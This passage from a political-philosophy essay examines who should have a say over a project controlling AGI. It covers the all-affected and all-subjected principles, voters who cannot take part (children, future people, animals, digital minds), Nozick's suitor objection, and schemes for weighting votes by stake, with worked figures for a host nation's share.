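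The strict version thus includes all of humanity in the decision to build, the choice of a political order, the main provisions on values, any general policy of stopping rivals, and decisions about access to what people need to live. It excludes most people from ordinary product choices. Theorists differ on whether to separate these matters in practice. Arrhenius attaches influence to particular decisions, while Fung attaches it to organisations, so somebody whose life the project deeply affects would have some influence over the whole project, perhaps including its subscription prices. Goodin's later essay allows for a federal arrangement in which distant people vote on the kinds of laws that systematically affect them and leave the rest to others. This looks like the best fit for AGI, but somebody has to sort the decisions into kinds. A change to the constitution that looks like routine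 maintenance might alter whom the AI obeys, and if the project does the sorting, it can exclude outsiders from almost any decision by classifying it as a product update.

### Those who cannot vote

"All of humanity" has so far meant adults who are alive now. Lagerspetz limits his definition to "competent adults" to set the other cases aside. But a controlling project would also affect children, people not yet born, animals, and possibly digital minds, meaning AI systems with their own experiences and interests.

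Children are the simplest case because they already exist, they will live with the results longer than anyone, and other people can speak for them until they grow up. But if the project's decisions are irreversible, there may be nothing left for them to vote on by the time they are adults.

People not yet born seem to pose a serious problem for the principle. As Tännsjö states the problem in *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, everyone affected by a decision should take part in it, but our decisions affect future people, who cannot take part, so the principle requires the impossible. Lagerspetz responds that the principle concerns people who can act politically, and the unborn cannot. On his view, a delegate for future people might improve a decision but would not be exercising anyone's right to participate.

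More surprisingly, Tännsjö denies that political decisions affect people in the distant future. A large policy change alters who meets whom and who has children when, so within a few generations the population consists of different people from those who would otherwise have lived. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought that after three centuries a community might contain nobody who would have been born whichever policy was chosen. A person born in 2400 into a world shaped by AGI could not complain that the decision to build it had made her life worse, because without that decision she would never have lived. If AGI kills everyone, nobody will be alive in 2400 to complain either. Tännsjö still thinks that a decision such as leaving dangerous nuclear waste behind can be wrong even if it wrongs no particular person. He holds that the explanation has to come from moral theory, because counting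 affected interests cannot provide it.

If he is right, the principle does not cover what many people consider the worst thing about extinction, the loss of all later generations. It still applies to everyone alive today, and to those who will be born soon whatever the project decides. Tännsjö also rejects the compromise of including only the affected people who can take part. He argues that this might bias the decision towards those included, and that it might be better to include none. This is hard to accept as advice about AGI, because some living people will make the decision in any case, and excluding the woman in Nairobi does not become fairer because her great-grandchildren cannot vote either.

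Arrhenius takes the opposite view and would give future people representatives, "guardian angels" who vote in the interests of people who do not yet exist (Bowman 2022, *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*). He found that with such representatives, some versions of the all-affected principle turn into total utilitarianism. This might happen because, if every possible person has a guardian and each guardian's vote counts in proportion to what is at stake, the option with the largest total well-being will tend to win. The people alive today would be a tiny minority of those represented. A project that planned to fill space with happy settlers could claim an overwhelming mandate from the settlers' guardians, even if everyone on Earth objected.

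Animals already exist, and a controlling project's decisions about farming or land could affect billions of them. If the principle is based on vital interests, an animal's interest in not suffering seems to qualify as well as many human interests do. The principle needs some limit on what counts as an interest, or it would also cover bacteria, which pursue goals in a loose sense. A common limit is the capacity to feel. Animals that can feel would still need human proxies, who could argue for their interests but could not ask them what they want.

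Digital minds combine all these difficulties. Bowman reports that Ludvig Beckman and Jonas Hultin Rosenberg conclude that the principle does not rule out including AI systems, but that a system would have to meet certain standards, both as a being whose interests matter and as one able to act politically. They are uncertain whether any system ever will. If some do, the project will have decided which of them exist and what they want, so Tännsjö's argument applies to their creation even more directly than to human descendants. Once they exist, decisions to copy, alter or delete them clearly affect them. But if each had a vote, the project could outvote humanity by running more copies designed to agree with it. Proxies with a number of votes fixed in advance would avoid the copying problem, but they would not help much if the project appointed them, because the minds they represented could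 not dismiss them.

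## Whether being affected gives a right to decide or only to be considered

Critics of the all-affected principle can accept that a controlling project would transform the life of the woman in Nairobi and still deny that she should have a say in what it does. People often have a great deal at stake in decisions that are not theirs to make. On this view, she may be entitled only to have the project consider her interests, and perhaps to a share of what it produces.

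### Suitors, candidates and bidders

The best-known example comes from the libertarian philosopher Robert Nozick. Four men want to marry the same woman. Her choice will greatly affect all four, along with anyone else who hopes to marry one of them, but nobody thinks that she and the four men should vote on whom she marries. The decision is hers, even if it badly hurts the men she turns down.

Nozick drew a general argument from cases like this. Some ways of affecting people, such as killing them or stealing from them, violate their rights, so nobody may do them. Other ways are within the rights of the person who acts, so the people affected have no say. Nozick doubted that any important decisions fell outside these two groups. He also imagined lending a bus for a year to people who come to depend on it. Asking for it back disrupts their lives, but the decision is still the owner's. An AI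 company could likewise argue that withdrawing its systems is its own decision, even if a country's hospitals had come to rely on them.

Two of Miller's examples involve no intimate choices, so limiting the principle to public organisations does not avoid them. A job candidate's whole career may be at stake, and the selection committee should judge her impartially on her merits, but she does not get a seat on the committee. Employees of firms bidding for a government contract may stand to gain or lose a lot of money, but they have no part in awarding the contract. Including them would make the decision worse, because they would favour their own firms.

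Miller considers two reasons why affected people should take part in a decision. The first is that taking part helps them protect their interests. He regards this as a utilitarian argument, which fails whenever participation would bias a decision that ought to be impartial, however much the participants have at stake. The second is that nobody may impose a decision on people unless they can join in the process of justifying it. Miller doubts that having interests at stake is enough to require this. Citing Ludvig Beckman, he thinks that people can in general demand that a decision-maker give their interests due consideration. He also quotes López-Guerra's remark that a claim to just treatment by a group is "quite different from being entitled to participate" in its decisions. Miller allows that some interests call for consultation, and that a few call for full inclusion.

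A defender of the principle might reply that job candidates do influence the committee, by presenting their credentials. Fung's broad idea of influence seems to allow this. Miller objects that this changes the meaning of "influence", since someone who submits an application takes no part in deciding on it. Likewise, a government that could apply to an AGI project for access to its systems, and then had to wait for an answer, would take no part in the decision.

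### Who, how and what

Valentini (2024), in *Who Should Decide*, distinguishes who should make a decision, how they should make it, and what they should decide. Marc should choose which charity gets his donation because the money is his. He should compare how effective the charities are, and there may be several good choices. A teacher, by contrast, sets the exam for her own course because this arrangement tends to produce the best exams.

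Hiring a lecturer is less clear-cut. The whole department could vote, or a small committee could choose, with or without outside experts. A full vote gives more people a sense of ownership but may deadlock a divided department. Valentini thinks the best procedure depends on the department, and more generally that no single principle determines who should decide. She treats democracy as one family of answers to that question, and thinks political communities have reason to adopt it when it serves values such as equality, security and respect for rights.

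In her view, the all-affected principle is more useful for determining how to decide. The woman with four suitors should be sensitive to the feelings of those she rejects, even though they have no vote. But even here the principle does not apply in every case. A hiring committee owes candidates fair and professional treatment, but it should not hire someone because he needs the salary most.

Valentini tests this view on two votes held in 2016. As an Italian citizen living in Britain, she could not vote in the referendum on leaving the European Union or in the US presidential election. Her exclusion from the referendum troubled her much more, although she thought she had more at stake in the American result. She could leave Britain, and later did, but she doubted that anyone could escape the effects of the Trump presidency. If a person's stake determined her right to vote, being excluded from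 the US election should have bothered her at least as much. She argues that the all-subjected principle does not explain the difference either.

She gives two reasons. The first is that Britain could easily have let long-term EU residents vote, whereas a worldwide vote for the US president would have been completely impractical, and she thinks a country cannot wrong people by failing to do the impossible. The second is that she had moved to Britain on the understanding that EU citizenship guaranteed her rights there, and the referendum threatened to change those terms without giving her a vote. She admits that this second reason is disputable, since every member state was always free to leave.

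The evidence here is one person's sense of grievance, and Valentini herself treats it as provisional. Her point about feasibility also proves less than it may seem to. The United States could not have registered billions of foreign voters in 2016, but it could have consulted other governments or accepted more limits on what a president may do to their citizens. Similarly, a project could be excused for not holding a world referendum on AGI, given the difficulty, but not for giving outsiders no say.

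Her point about changed terms applies more clearly to AGI than to Brexit. EU treaties let members leave, but no similar understanding among states lets one country take control of all the others. People have planned their lives on the assumption that their own governments, good or bad, would make most of their laws, and a controlling project could end that arrangement without asking them.

Valentini's method is harder to apply to a controlling project than to a university. People broadly agree that a university exists for teaching and research, so they can ask which hiring procedure serves those ends, but they disagree about whether a controlling project should exist to protect its host nation, enrich its shareholders or benefit humanity. Somebody would have to choose its purpose before anyone could ask who was best placed to pursue it, and outsiders could reasonably want a say in that choice.

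### Prior rights and unequal power

One reply to the suitor example is that the all-affected principle applies only within the rights people already have. The woman has a right to choose her husband, so the principle doesn't apply to her choice. Warren, in *Equity, Social Justice, and the All-Affected Principle*, justifies this limit by tying the principle to two essential interests: self-development, which means developing the abilities needed to realise one's potential, and self-determination, which means governing one's own life, individually and with others. A vote on the marriage would sacrifice the woman's self-determination to the preferences of four men, so the principle itself counts against holding one. A rejected suitor loses a marriage he wanted, but he can still govern his own life.

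Warren rejects the argument from a person's autonomy to a state's. He holds that individuals are the moral units of a democracy, and that states are justified by the conditions they provide for people's self-development and self-determination. A state therefore cannot appeal to its members' autonomy to excuse damaging the autonomy of non-members. If he is right, a host nation cannot justify excluding outsiders by comparing itself to the woman choosing a husband.

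Valentini thinks the appeal to prior rights is incomplete. Even if the university has the right to hire, the all-affected principle seems to support a vote of the whole department, since the appointment affects all its members. The principle doesn't explain why a small committee with outside experts can be just as acceptable. This is a good objection to the principle as a complete theory of who decides. It matters less if the principle is only used to identify serious exclusions, because a lecturer left off one hiring committee has not lost control of her life.

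Another reply shifts the principle's focus from decisions and their effects towards the relationships of power that make harmful decisions possible. Sean Gray takes this view, as Fung and Gray summarise it, and wants people to be able to defend themselves against domination and against others deciding for them what is theirs to decide. Warren similarly looks for relationships in which people depend on and are vulnerable to one another.

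Suppose a controlling project considers cutting off Kenya's access to its systems and decides against it. Nothing has changed for the Kenyans, so they have little to complain about on an account based only on actual effects. But the project could still cut them off next week, for any reason or none. On the power-based reading, that power already gives them grounds for complaint, whether or not the project is likely to use it.

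This reading also explains the difference between the outsider and the job candidate. A candidate whom one university rejects can apply to another. If a single institution employed every academic in the world, she would depend on it for her whole career. She still should not sit on the committee that judges her application, but she would have a strong claim to a say in the institution's rules for hiring and firing. Similarly, outsiders do not need a vote on each of an AGI project's appointments or product launches. They have a much better claim to a say over its powers and general rules, because they have no way to leave.

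Carens (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle and Immigration*, accepts that the woman in Nozick's example should alone choose among her suitors, but points out that other people had restricted her options. When Nozick published the example in the 1970s, she could not legally marry another woman, and staying single carried severe legal and social restrictions. A controlling project could likewise leave every country free to refuse its terms while making sure that refusal meant poverty.

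Carens also warns against expecting too much from inclusion. A group can include everyone it should and still decide unjustly, and some options should be ruled out no matter who votes. If all of humanity voted on how to use AGI, the majority would still have no right to use it to enslave a small nation.

### Is building AGI like choosing a spouse?

A developer could argue that it owns its computers, employs willing researchers and sells to willing customers. It may affect strangers enormously, but it does so by exercising its rights, as the woman does when she marries. For ordinary software this is a good argument. A translation program may put thousands of foreign translators out of work, which affects them more than most laws do, but few people would give them a veto over its release.

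The comparison fails when the technology might kill people who have nothing to do with it, because the woman's choice of husband does not put the rejected suitors at risk of death. Even on Nozick's view, owning something does not give the owner a right to kill bystanders with it. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) argues that developers are not on track to solve alignment before they build superintelligence, and that AI able to disempower humanity permanently would pose an irreversible risk. Developers may think the risk is smaller, but according to a forum post, *How reasonable is taking extinction risk*, the leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have all publicly said that AI could cause human extinction.

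Driving also puts strangers at risk without a vote before each trip, but the risk per trip is tiny, and most people who bear it also benefit from driving and can vote on the traffic laws. The woman in Nairobi imposes no comparable danger on the project's engineers, and she can't vote on the laws that govern them. Unlike the right to refuse a suitor, any right to build AGI therefore depends on how large the risk is and what rules surround it.

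*Smart Enough to Go Extinct* (2026) puts the burden of proof on those who want to build AGI, who should have to show that the risks are manageable. The paper does not call for a ban. Somebody has to judge whether the developers have met the burden. If the developers judge their own case, the requirement achieves very little, and if the host government does it, outsiders depend on a body they cannot vote out.

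Nozick could respond that if building AGI violates people's rights, it should be forbidden regardless of any vote, because a majority cannot authorise Russian roulette with a minority's lives. This reply is strong when the violation is clear. It is weaker here because a ban could also lead to deaths if AGI would have cured diseases, and informed people disagree about how likely each outcome is. Somebody has to decide how much risk is acceptable when people may die either way. Nozick doubted that any such decisions were left over once rights were settled, but this looks like one, since it is neither plainly within the developer's rights nor plainly a violation of anyone else's.

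The comparison with marriage would fail even if the project could prove its system was perfectly safe. A controlling project gains the power to determine how everyone else may live, whereas a woman who rejects suitors gains no power over them. A right to do research or run a business does not include that power.

### Consideration without power

If outsiders can claim only due consideration, they need some way to tell whether they are getting it. A rejected candidate for a university job can often ask for reasons, compare her record with the appointee's, and complain to the university. If she suspects discrimination, she can sue. A losing bidder can often ask a court to review the award. In a democracy, these people can also vote for the legislators who write the rules on hiring and public contracts. They can do without a vote on the particular decision partly because they have these protections.

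By default, a controlling project could keep its reasoning secret from outsiders, its own AI might write the assessment of how a decision would affect Kenya, and no foreign court could make the project reconsider. Fung and Gray count a duty to review the effects on other people as a weak form of influence, but in their example, laws and regulations impose that duty. The host nation's legislature could pass such a law to benefit foreigners and repeal it a year later, and the foreigners could not vote against the repeal.

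A well-meaning project might publish its reasoning and invite independent inspectors, which would let outsiders find out when it had ignored them. But outsiders would also need somebody to hear their complaints and some means of making the project change course. If they had all this, they would already have a say, even without a vote. Warren counts legal standing, protest, representation by advocacy groups and the ability to leave among the ways people can exercise influence. Guaranteeing outsiders consideration is therefore closer to giving them a say than it first appears.

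Parents, judges and trustees protect people who have no power over them, but parents and trustees are subject to legal supervision, and other judges can overturn a bad ruling. Outsiders could rely on guardians in a similar way only if somebody independent of the project could replace guardians who stopped protecting them.

In some cases, Miller would give outsiders more than consideration. He thinks that people whose lives a decision-maker shapes through enforceable rules should have a part in making those rules, so if the project governed Kenya, Kenyans could claim inclusion on his view too. The disagreement matters most for decisions that affect Kenyans without binding them, such as whether to sell them a medicine.

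### When the excluded are the majority

Miller's warning that existing voters can outvote newcomers applies mainly when the newcomers are a minority. People outside an American AGI project would make up 95.8% of a world electorate, assuming each country's share of the vote matched its share of the population. Even if every American voted to build, the proposal would fail if a little over 52% of everyone else voted against it. If Americans split 60 to 40 in favour, about 50.4% of everyone else could defeat it. American votes could change the result only if the rest of the world was almost evenly divided.

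But outsiders would not vote as a bloc. They might approve the project, or reject it for reasons unrelated to Kenya. Kenya has less than 1% of the world's population, so a coalition of larger countries could outvote it as easily as the Americans could now ignore it. Miller's warning therefore still applies to each excluded country, though not to outsiders as a whole.

A single vote would almost never change the result of a world election, but the same is true of an American presidential election. If this cancelled the claim of the woman in Nairobi, it would cancel every American's claim too.

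Miller also thinks that people may have no claim to join a decision if they have "sinister interests", meaning interests opposed to those of most existing members. A host government might apply this term to foreigners who would vote to take its technology. But those foreigners would outnumber its own citizens by almost 23 to 1, and it is hard to see why the smaller group's interests should be the standard for judging the larger group's.

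On Miller's account, voters can have roughly equal influence over a series of decisions, because each can expect to win some of the time. A single irreversible decision about AGI would not give the losers another chance. Countries with the most to lose might therefore want a guarantee or a veto as well as a vote.

### A share of the benefits

Outsiders may also have a claim to material benefits, independent of any claim to take part in decisions. In *The Case for Globally Beneficial Technology*, Gabriel and Kasirzadeh (2026) argue that everyone in the world is entitled to benefit materially from advanced technology. They begin by contrasting two inventions. In the early 1600s, the Chamberlens, a family of barber-surgeons in London, developed forceps that could save mothers and babies in difficult births. They kept the design secret for more than three generations to protect their business,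 and the instrument spread only after Jan Palfijn publicly demonstrated a similar one in 1723. In 1959, the Volvo engineer Nils Bohlin invented the modern three-point seat belt, and Volvo let other manufacturers use the patent royalty-free. The design has since saved an estimated 250,000 to 350,000 lives in the United States alone.

The drivers saved by Volvo's seat belt had no vote at the company, and few would have wanted one. Women in labour needed the Chamberlens' forceps far more than a say in how the Chamberlens ran their business. A company can therefore share its benefits widely while keeping every decision to itself. Someone who accepts Nozick's point about the suitors, or who thinks outsiders are owed only due consideration in decisions, could still agree that outsiders have a claim to benefit.

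Gabriel and Kasirzadeh distinguish this claim to benefit from a right to a say in how a technology is governed, which they say probably also exists for many advanced technologies. They base the claim on five arguments, about human rights, the duty to help others, the luck of where one is born, the shared knowledge behind every invention, and injustice in the global economy. The human rights argument draws partly on the Universal Declaration of 1948, which gives everyone a right to share in the benefits of science. This argument is strongest for people with urgent needs, and Gabriel and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that it no longer applies once those needs are met. It might give the woman in Nairobi a claim to a malaria cure, but the other arguments would have to support any claim to a share of the wealth beyond that.

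The claim to benefit bears most directly on who gets access, which is one of a controlling project's five main decisions. It gives the project a reason to build AGI that helps everyone, but it does not determine how much risk the project may impose on them while building it. It also does not settle the political order, since a project could make everyone in Kenya rich and still govern them without asking them.

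A claim to benefit also has to hold when people disagree about how much the project owes. Once other manufacturers had learned to make Bohlin's seat belt, they no longer depended on Volvo's goodwill. But a project that supplied medical care through systems in its own data centres could reduce the service or attach new conditions at any time. If Kenyans had a right to the care but no say over the project, they would have to rely on the people running it to decide what it owed them.

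## Equal votes or votes in proportion to what is at stake

If outsiders do get votes on a controlling project, the all-affected principle gives little support to the obvious rule of one person, one vote. The principle lets a person vote because a decision affects her, so someone affected ten times as much seems to have a stronger claim. Fung and Gray recount that Dahl saw this difficulty in 1970, when he asked whether people who pay more tax should then have more say.

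Governments once ran elections that allotted votes roughly in proportion to stakes. Lagerspetz describes local elections in Sweden and Finland in which a voter had from 1 to 100 votes, depending on how much tax he paid. Defenders of such systems argued partly that public decisions affected property owners more. Lagerspetz calls the systems instruments of class domination but finds the reasoning consistent. A host nation could similarly argue that its citizens' votes on AGI should count for more because they would fund the project and live beside its data centres.

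### Power in proportion to stakes

Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in *Democracy and Proportionality* (2010), propose that each person's power over a decision should be proportional to her stake in it. Like Arrhenius, they measure stakes by comparing the options with each other. They compare how well a person's life would go under each option, and money is only part of that. Feeling strongly about an issue does not by itself give someone a stake. On their proposal, equal votes are right when stakes are roughly equal, as they think is the case in most national elections, and people with nothing at stake get no vote.

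Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that every election so far has used unequal weights, because citizens get one vote and everybody else gets zero. On this view, a referendum held only in the host nation also weights votes unequally, and that weighting needs to be justified. They think their principle calls for some kind of world government, since many issues now have worldwide consequences.

They defend it partly on grounds of respect and autonomy. If people with little at stake can outvote people with a great deal at stake, the latter lose control of their own lives. The other defence is a small theorem. Let *I*(x) measure how well a person fares under option x, and let *f* be a function that counts a gain for more when the person is worse off. In a choice between x and y, her vote has the weight

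|*f*(*I*(x)) − *f*(*I*(y))|

If everyone votes for the option that is better for them, the weighted majority always picks the option with the larger total of *f*(*I*), because each side's votes add up to what that side stands to gain or lose. Suppose, ignoring *f*, that 60 people would each gain 1 unit from a data centre, while 40 neighbours would each lose 3. With equal votes, the data centre wins 60 to 40, although it does twice as much harm as good. With weighted votes, it loses 120 to 60.

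The weights have to be set separately for each pair of options. A Kenyan's vote would count for very little on the launch date but a lot on whether to launch at all.

### Two rival schemes

In *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes*, Angell and Huseby (2020) defend a similar rule. A person's share of the votes on a decision should match her share of its total effect on everyone's interests, whatever votes she has elsewhere. They imagine three people voting on three proposals. Each person has a large stake in passing a different proposal and a small stake in defeating the other two. With equal votes, every proposal fails 2 to 1, so everyone loses the one that matters most to her. If votes instead match stakes, and the large stake is 5 and the small ones are 1 each, the person with the most at stake in a proposal has five-sevenths of the votes on it, and all three pass.

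Goodin and Ana Tanasoca would instead give each person the same total voting power to divide among all the decisions that affect them. Angell and Huseby object with the case of Albert, who votes in France, and Brita, who votes in Sweden. Each falls in love with someone in Australia and starts to care about its border rules. Because France is more powerful than Sweden, Albert has already used more of his allotment. His vote in Australia would therefore count for less than Brita's, which seems unfair because the rules matter equally to both. Outsiders might still like the scheme, because Americans would use much of their allotment voting for the government of a very powerful country and so would get less than an equal vote on the project.

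Angell and Huseby also reject Brighouse and Fleurbaey's function *f* because it builds one theory of justice into the voting weights. People disagree about justice, they argue, and should settle the matter democratically. This is a fair objection. They also claim that, on Brighouse and Fleurbaey's view, two equally well-off people have equal stakes even if a decision transforms one life and barely touches the other. That looks like a misreading. The 2010 formula weights each person's vote by the difference the decision makes to them, so the person whose life it transforms gets a much larger vote. The two views are also closer than they appear, since Angell and Huseby themselves think autonomy matters more for people who have little of it.

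### The host nation's share

Let the host nation have 4.2% of the world's people, as the United States does, and let *k* be the average citizen's stake divided by the average outsider's. The host's proportional share of the votes is then

0.042*k* / (0.042*k* + 0.958)

| *k* | Host nation's share |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.1% |
| 1 | 4.2% |
| 3 | 11.6% |
| 10 | 30.5% |
| 22.8 | 50% |
| 100 | 81.4% |

The host gets a majority only if *k* is above about 22.8 (0.958 divided by 0.042). No value of *k* gives it 100%, so a rule that only its citizens may vote is proportionate only if outsiders have nothing at stake. The formula is mainly useful for ruling out some shares even when nobody knows the right one. Someone who thinks that Americans have five times as much at stake as other people can defend a share of 18% for them, but not a majority.

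Smaller groups need a much larger *k*. For a company's 5,000 employees to hold a majority against the rest of the world's 8 billion people, each would need about 1.6 million times the average outsider's stake. A coalition with a tenth of the world's population would need a *k* above 9.

The formula cannot determine *k*. It also works with averages, so it gives a chip engineer in Taiwan and a herder in Chad the same weight. A share of the votes is also different from a share of the power. At *k* = 23 the host has 50.2% of the votes, and if its citizens all vote the same way, the other 49.8% cannot change the result. Bengtson and Nielsen (2025) similarly argue in *Having enough of a say* that when two people are dividing a cake and one has a majority of the votes, it hardly matters whether the other has 49% or 1%. In reply to a similar worry, Brighouse and Fleurbaey say that votes are a reasonable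 measure of power in a large electorate. That seems right for millions of people voting independently, but not for countries voting as blocs.

### Which stakes for which decisions

On the risk of human extinction, *k* should be close to 1, because everyone has one life to lose. It might be slightly below 1, since many poorer countries have younger populations with more years ahead of them. An American may have other interests at stake, such as her job or her country's standing. But for *k* to exceed 22.8, those interests would have to matter to her almost 22 times as much as the risk to her life.

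The decision to build AGI is harder because it brings benefits as well as risk, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey's formula counts only the net difference. Suppose that death counts as a loss of 1,000 units and that building AGI carries a 1% risk of killing everyone, an average loss of 10 units per person. If AGI also brings each American 16 units of benefit and each outsider 9.8, the American is 6 units better off and the outsider 0.2 worse off. Then *k* is 30, and Americans get 57% of the votes. If the risk is 2% instead, the American is 4 units worse off and the outsider 10.2 worse off, so *k* falls to about 0.4 and the American share drops below 2%. A change of one percentage point in the estimated risk thus takes Americans from a majority to almost no votes, and informed people's estimates differ by far more than that.

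Netting benefits against dangers seems odd in any case. In the 1% example, the outsider could gain a great deal or lose her life, and she gets almost no say because the two nearly cancel. Angell and Huseby's measure seems better here. It depends on how many of a person's interests a decision affects, how important each is to her, and how far the decision affects it. If a benefit doesn't cancel a danger, *k* stays fairly close to 1 as long as the danger to life is the largest item.

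For the other worldwide decisions, *k* is probably near 1 or below it. The rules about whom the AI obeys, and the political order that follows, determine everyone's political freedom, so *k* is probably near 1 for decisions about them. For the decision whether to sell a malaria cure in Africa, *k* should be far below 1, because few Americans catch malaria.

The value of *k* is much higher for domestic matters, such as how to tax the project's profits, whether to retrain American workers who lose their jobs, or where to put a data centre. Most outsiders have almost nothing at stake in whether a data centre goes to Ohio or Texas, so *k* could be in the thousands. But most Americans have almost nothing at stake either. If Americans should outvote Kenyans on the site for this reason, Ohioans and Texans should also outvote Californians, so the argument does not specifically support a national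 electorate. It also does not apply to whether to build enough data centres to train a far more powerful system.

Since *k* varies so much, no single share of the votes suits everything the project does. Ordinary institutions mostly handle this by giving different decisions to different groups instead of weighting votes. Fung and Gray mention parent–teacher associations, which are normally open to a school's parents and teachers but not to everyone in the neighbourhood, and they quote Dahl's count of 1,467 separate political entities around New York. A project could similarly let the host nation decide on taxes and sites, and let a worldwide electorate decide whether to build. This would achieve most of the purpose of proportional voting without requiring anyone to calculate *k*.

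### Who would measure the stakes

Lagerspetz argues that people could weight votes by stakes only if they first agreed on what the issues are, which interests they affect, by how much, and how to balance those interests fairly. He objects that people argue about exactly these things in politics, so weighted voting requires them to have already settled their hardest disputes.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey's partial answer is that one can often tell roughly how much a decision matters to people without knowing which way they will vote. This works for the data centre, where a map shows who lives nearby, but not for the decision to build AGI, at least on their own formula. An official would have to estimate the risk in order to calculate the net stakes, and would then already have an opinion on whether to build.

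The official would also be under pressure. A host nation that could raise the accepted value of *k* from 3 to 23 would turn its 11.6% of the votes into a majority, so it would have a strong incentive to stress its costs and dangers. Outsiders would have the opposite incentive. Brighouse and Fleurbaey note that once the weights are fixed, voters gain nothing by voting insincerely in a choice between two options. They could still gain, however, by exaggerating while the weights are being set.

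One way to discourage exaggeration is to charge for it. In *Voting Squared*, Posner and Weyl (2015) propose quadratic voting, in which the price of votes is the square of the number bought, so one vote costs $1 and ten cost $100. Each extra vote costs more than the last, and people stop buying when the next one is no longer worth it to them. But $100 is a few hours' pay for someone who earns $80,000 a year and more than two weeks' pay for someone who earns $2,000. Giving everyone an equal budget of voting credits would remove the advantage of being rich. It would also weaken the deterrent, because people only have a reason to save credits if later votes matter, and few later votes would matter much compared with a decision that could end the world or settle who runs it. Most people would spend all their credits at once and so have the same number of votes.

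Differences in wealth also affect the stakes. An extra $1,000 raises an income of $80,000 by 1.25% and an income of $2,000 by 50%. If stakes depend on the proportional change, measured on a logarithmic scale, the poorer person has about 33 times as much at stake. The richer person would need a gain of $40,000 to have an equal stake. A host nation therefore cannot establish a high *k* just by showing that its citizens would gain or lose more dollars. The old Swedish and Finnish elections used tax paid as the measure of stakes, so they gave the most votes to the people to whom a given sum of money mattered least.

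Leaving the matter to bargaining would be even worse. The philosopher Thomas Christiano, whose argument Fung and Gray summarise, observes that the party with more at stake usually has less bargaining power. A poor worker needs the job more than a restaurant owner needs that particular worker, so the owner can set the terms. A country that depended on the project for medicine would be in the worker's position.

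*Proportionality in its place* (2025) explores a way to do without official weights. In its scheme, voters also act as adjudicators, each weighing everyone's claims by how much the decision affects the person making them. If only the host nation's citizens voted, outsiders would depend on those citizens' goodwill. A worldwide electorate would at least spread the judging of stakes among people with different interests.

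### Equal votes and equal status

Another objection would apply even if everyone agreed on the stakes. The philosophers Elizabeth Anderson and Niko Kolodny value democracy as a way for people to live together as equals, which they hold requires one person, one vote. Bengtson and Nielsen add that giving some people two votes and others one easily conveys that those with one vote are lesser citizens. At *k* = 3, a Kenyan's vote would count for a third of an American's, which would remind many Kenyans of colonial rule.

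Andreas Bengtson replies in his 2020 dissertation, which has the same title as Valentini's chapter, *Who Should Decide?* He compares a doctor with an uneducated person in the same country. The doctor can emigrate more easily, so a bad law is less of a threat to her control over her life. If each has one vote, the uneducated person can complain that equal votes give the doctor's autonomy more weight than his. In *One person, one vote and the importance of baseline*, Bengtson argues more broadly that the reasons behind the leading views on inclusion cannot robustly justify equal votes.

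His reply is convincing where the extra votes go to the more vulnerable person and everyone can see why. A high *k* for the host nation would instead give extra votes to citizens of an already powerful country, based on figures that country would have a strong incentive to inflate. Equal votes also lose little accuracy where stakes are nearly equal. If the true *k* were 1.5, Americans would have 6.2% of the votes under proportional voting and 4.2% under equal voting, a difference that would rarely change a result.

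People with unusually large stakes could get a say in ways other than extra votes. Warren distinguishes equal entitlements, such as the right to vote, from what he calls equities, which grow with the effect on a person's essential interests. A country that expected to lose its main industry to AGI might get a formal hearing, while its citizens kept the same vote as everyone else.

The host nation cannot use the equal-status objection to deny outsiders a vote altogether, because if having a third of a vote marks someone as an inferior, having no vote does so more clearly.

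## The all-subjected principle

A host government could avoid arguing about stakes by rejecting the all-affected principle in favor of its main rival, the all-subjected principle. Under this principle, the woman in Nairobi has a claim to a say only if the project, or the state behind it, binds or coerces her, however much she stands to gain or lose. A foreign tariff that ruins a Kenyan tea farmer affects her badly but doesn't require her to do anything. Kenya's own tax law does, so she should have a vote in Kenya.

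Dahl praised the all-affected principle in 1970. In 1989 he wrote that the demos should include "all adults subject to the binding collective decisions of the association" (quoted in Miller), except people who are just passing through and people who cannot look after themselves. His wording does not specify what makes someone subject to a decision. Andrić (2020) points out in *Is the All-Subjected Principle Extensionally Adequate?* that other theorists have worded the principle in many ways, which often amount to different versions of it.

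### Three senses of subjection

A person might be subject to a decision-maker in any of these senses:

- *Legally bound.* A law imposes a duty on her, whether or not anyone would enforce it.
- *Coerced.* Somebody uses force against her or threatens her with a penalty.
- *Under command.* Somebody gives her orders that people in fact treat as binding and generally obey.

All three usually hold at once for someone living in an ordinary state, but one can hold without another. Sweden's law against jaywalking carries no fine, so it binds pedestrians without threatening them. A mugger coerces his victim without any law. Pupils follow a teacher's instructions, usually without thinking about law or force.

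Defenders of the principle usually base it on autonomy. Rousseau and Kant held that a free person obeys laws she gives herself, and voting is as close as most people come to writing the law. In Miller's more practical version, someone who lives under rules that others enforce is at risk of domination, and being able to speak and vote on those rules gives her partial protection.

Valentini, in *Who Should Decide*, doubts that voting literally preserves autonomy. An outvoted minority has to obey a law it thinks wrong, just as it would have without a vote. She thinks participation mostly expresses people's equal status and gives them a sense of ownership. This is a good objection to the idea that a Kenyan with one vote in eight billion would be governing herself. It is a weaker objection to Miller's argument, because a project that had to win votes in Kenya would have some reason not to mistreat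 Kenyans.

The all-subjected principle appealed to those who thought the all-affected principle included far too many people. A state's decisions affect people everywhere, but its laws seem to bind only the people on its territory, who are roughly the people who vote there now. If this were right, an AGI project in the United States could transform life in Nairobi without owing anyone there a vote.

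### Laws that claim the whole world

Goodin attacked this expectation in a 2016 article, *Enfranchising All Subjected, Worldwide*. States now have laws against terrorism and drug trafficking that apply to crimes committed anywhere in the world, and states sometimes enforce these laws abroad. Anyone who hopes the principle will keep electorates near their present size will therefore be "sorely disappointed". In *Proximity Principle, Adieu*, he adds that people tend to drop the principle quickly once he shows them this.

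The legal facts support him. Criminal law is usually territorial, but a number of American criminal laws apply abroad, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Extraterritorial Application of American Criminal Law* (2023). The USA PATRIOT Act of 2001, for example, forbids anyone anywhere to give "material support" to terrorists. According to *Extraterritoriality's Empire*, a state may apply its laws to foreigners outside its borders if their conduct has a substantial effect inside the state, harms its citizens, or is directed against its security. For piracy, genocide and a few other crimes, no connection with the state is necessary. A host nation that wanted to outlaw AGI projects abroad would probably cite its security.

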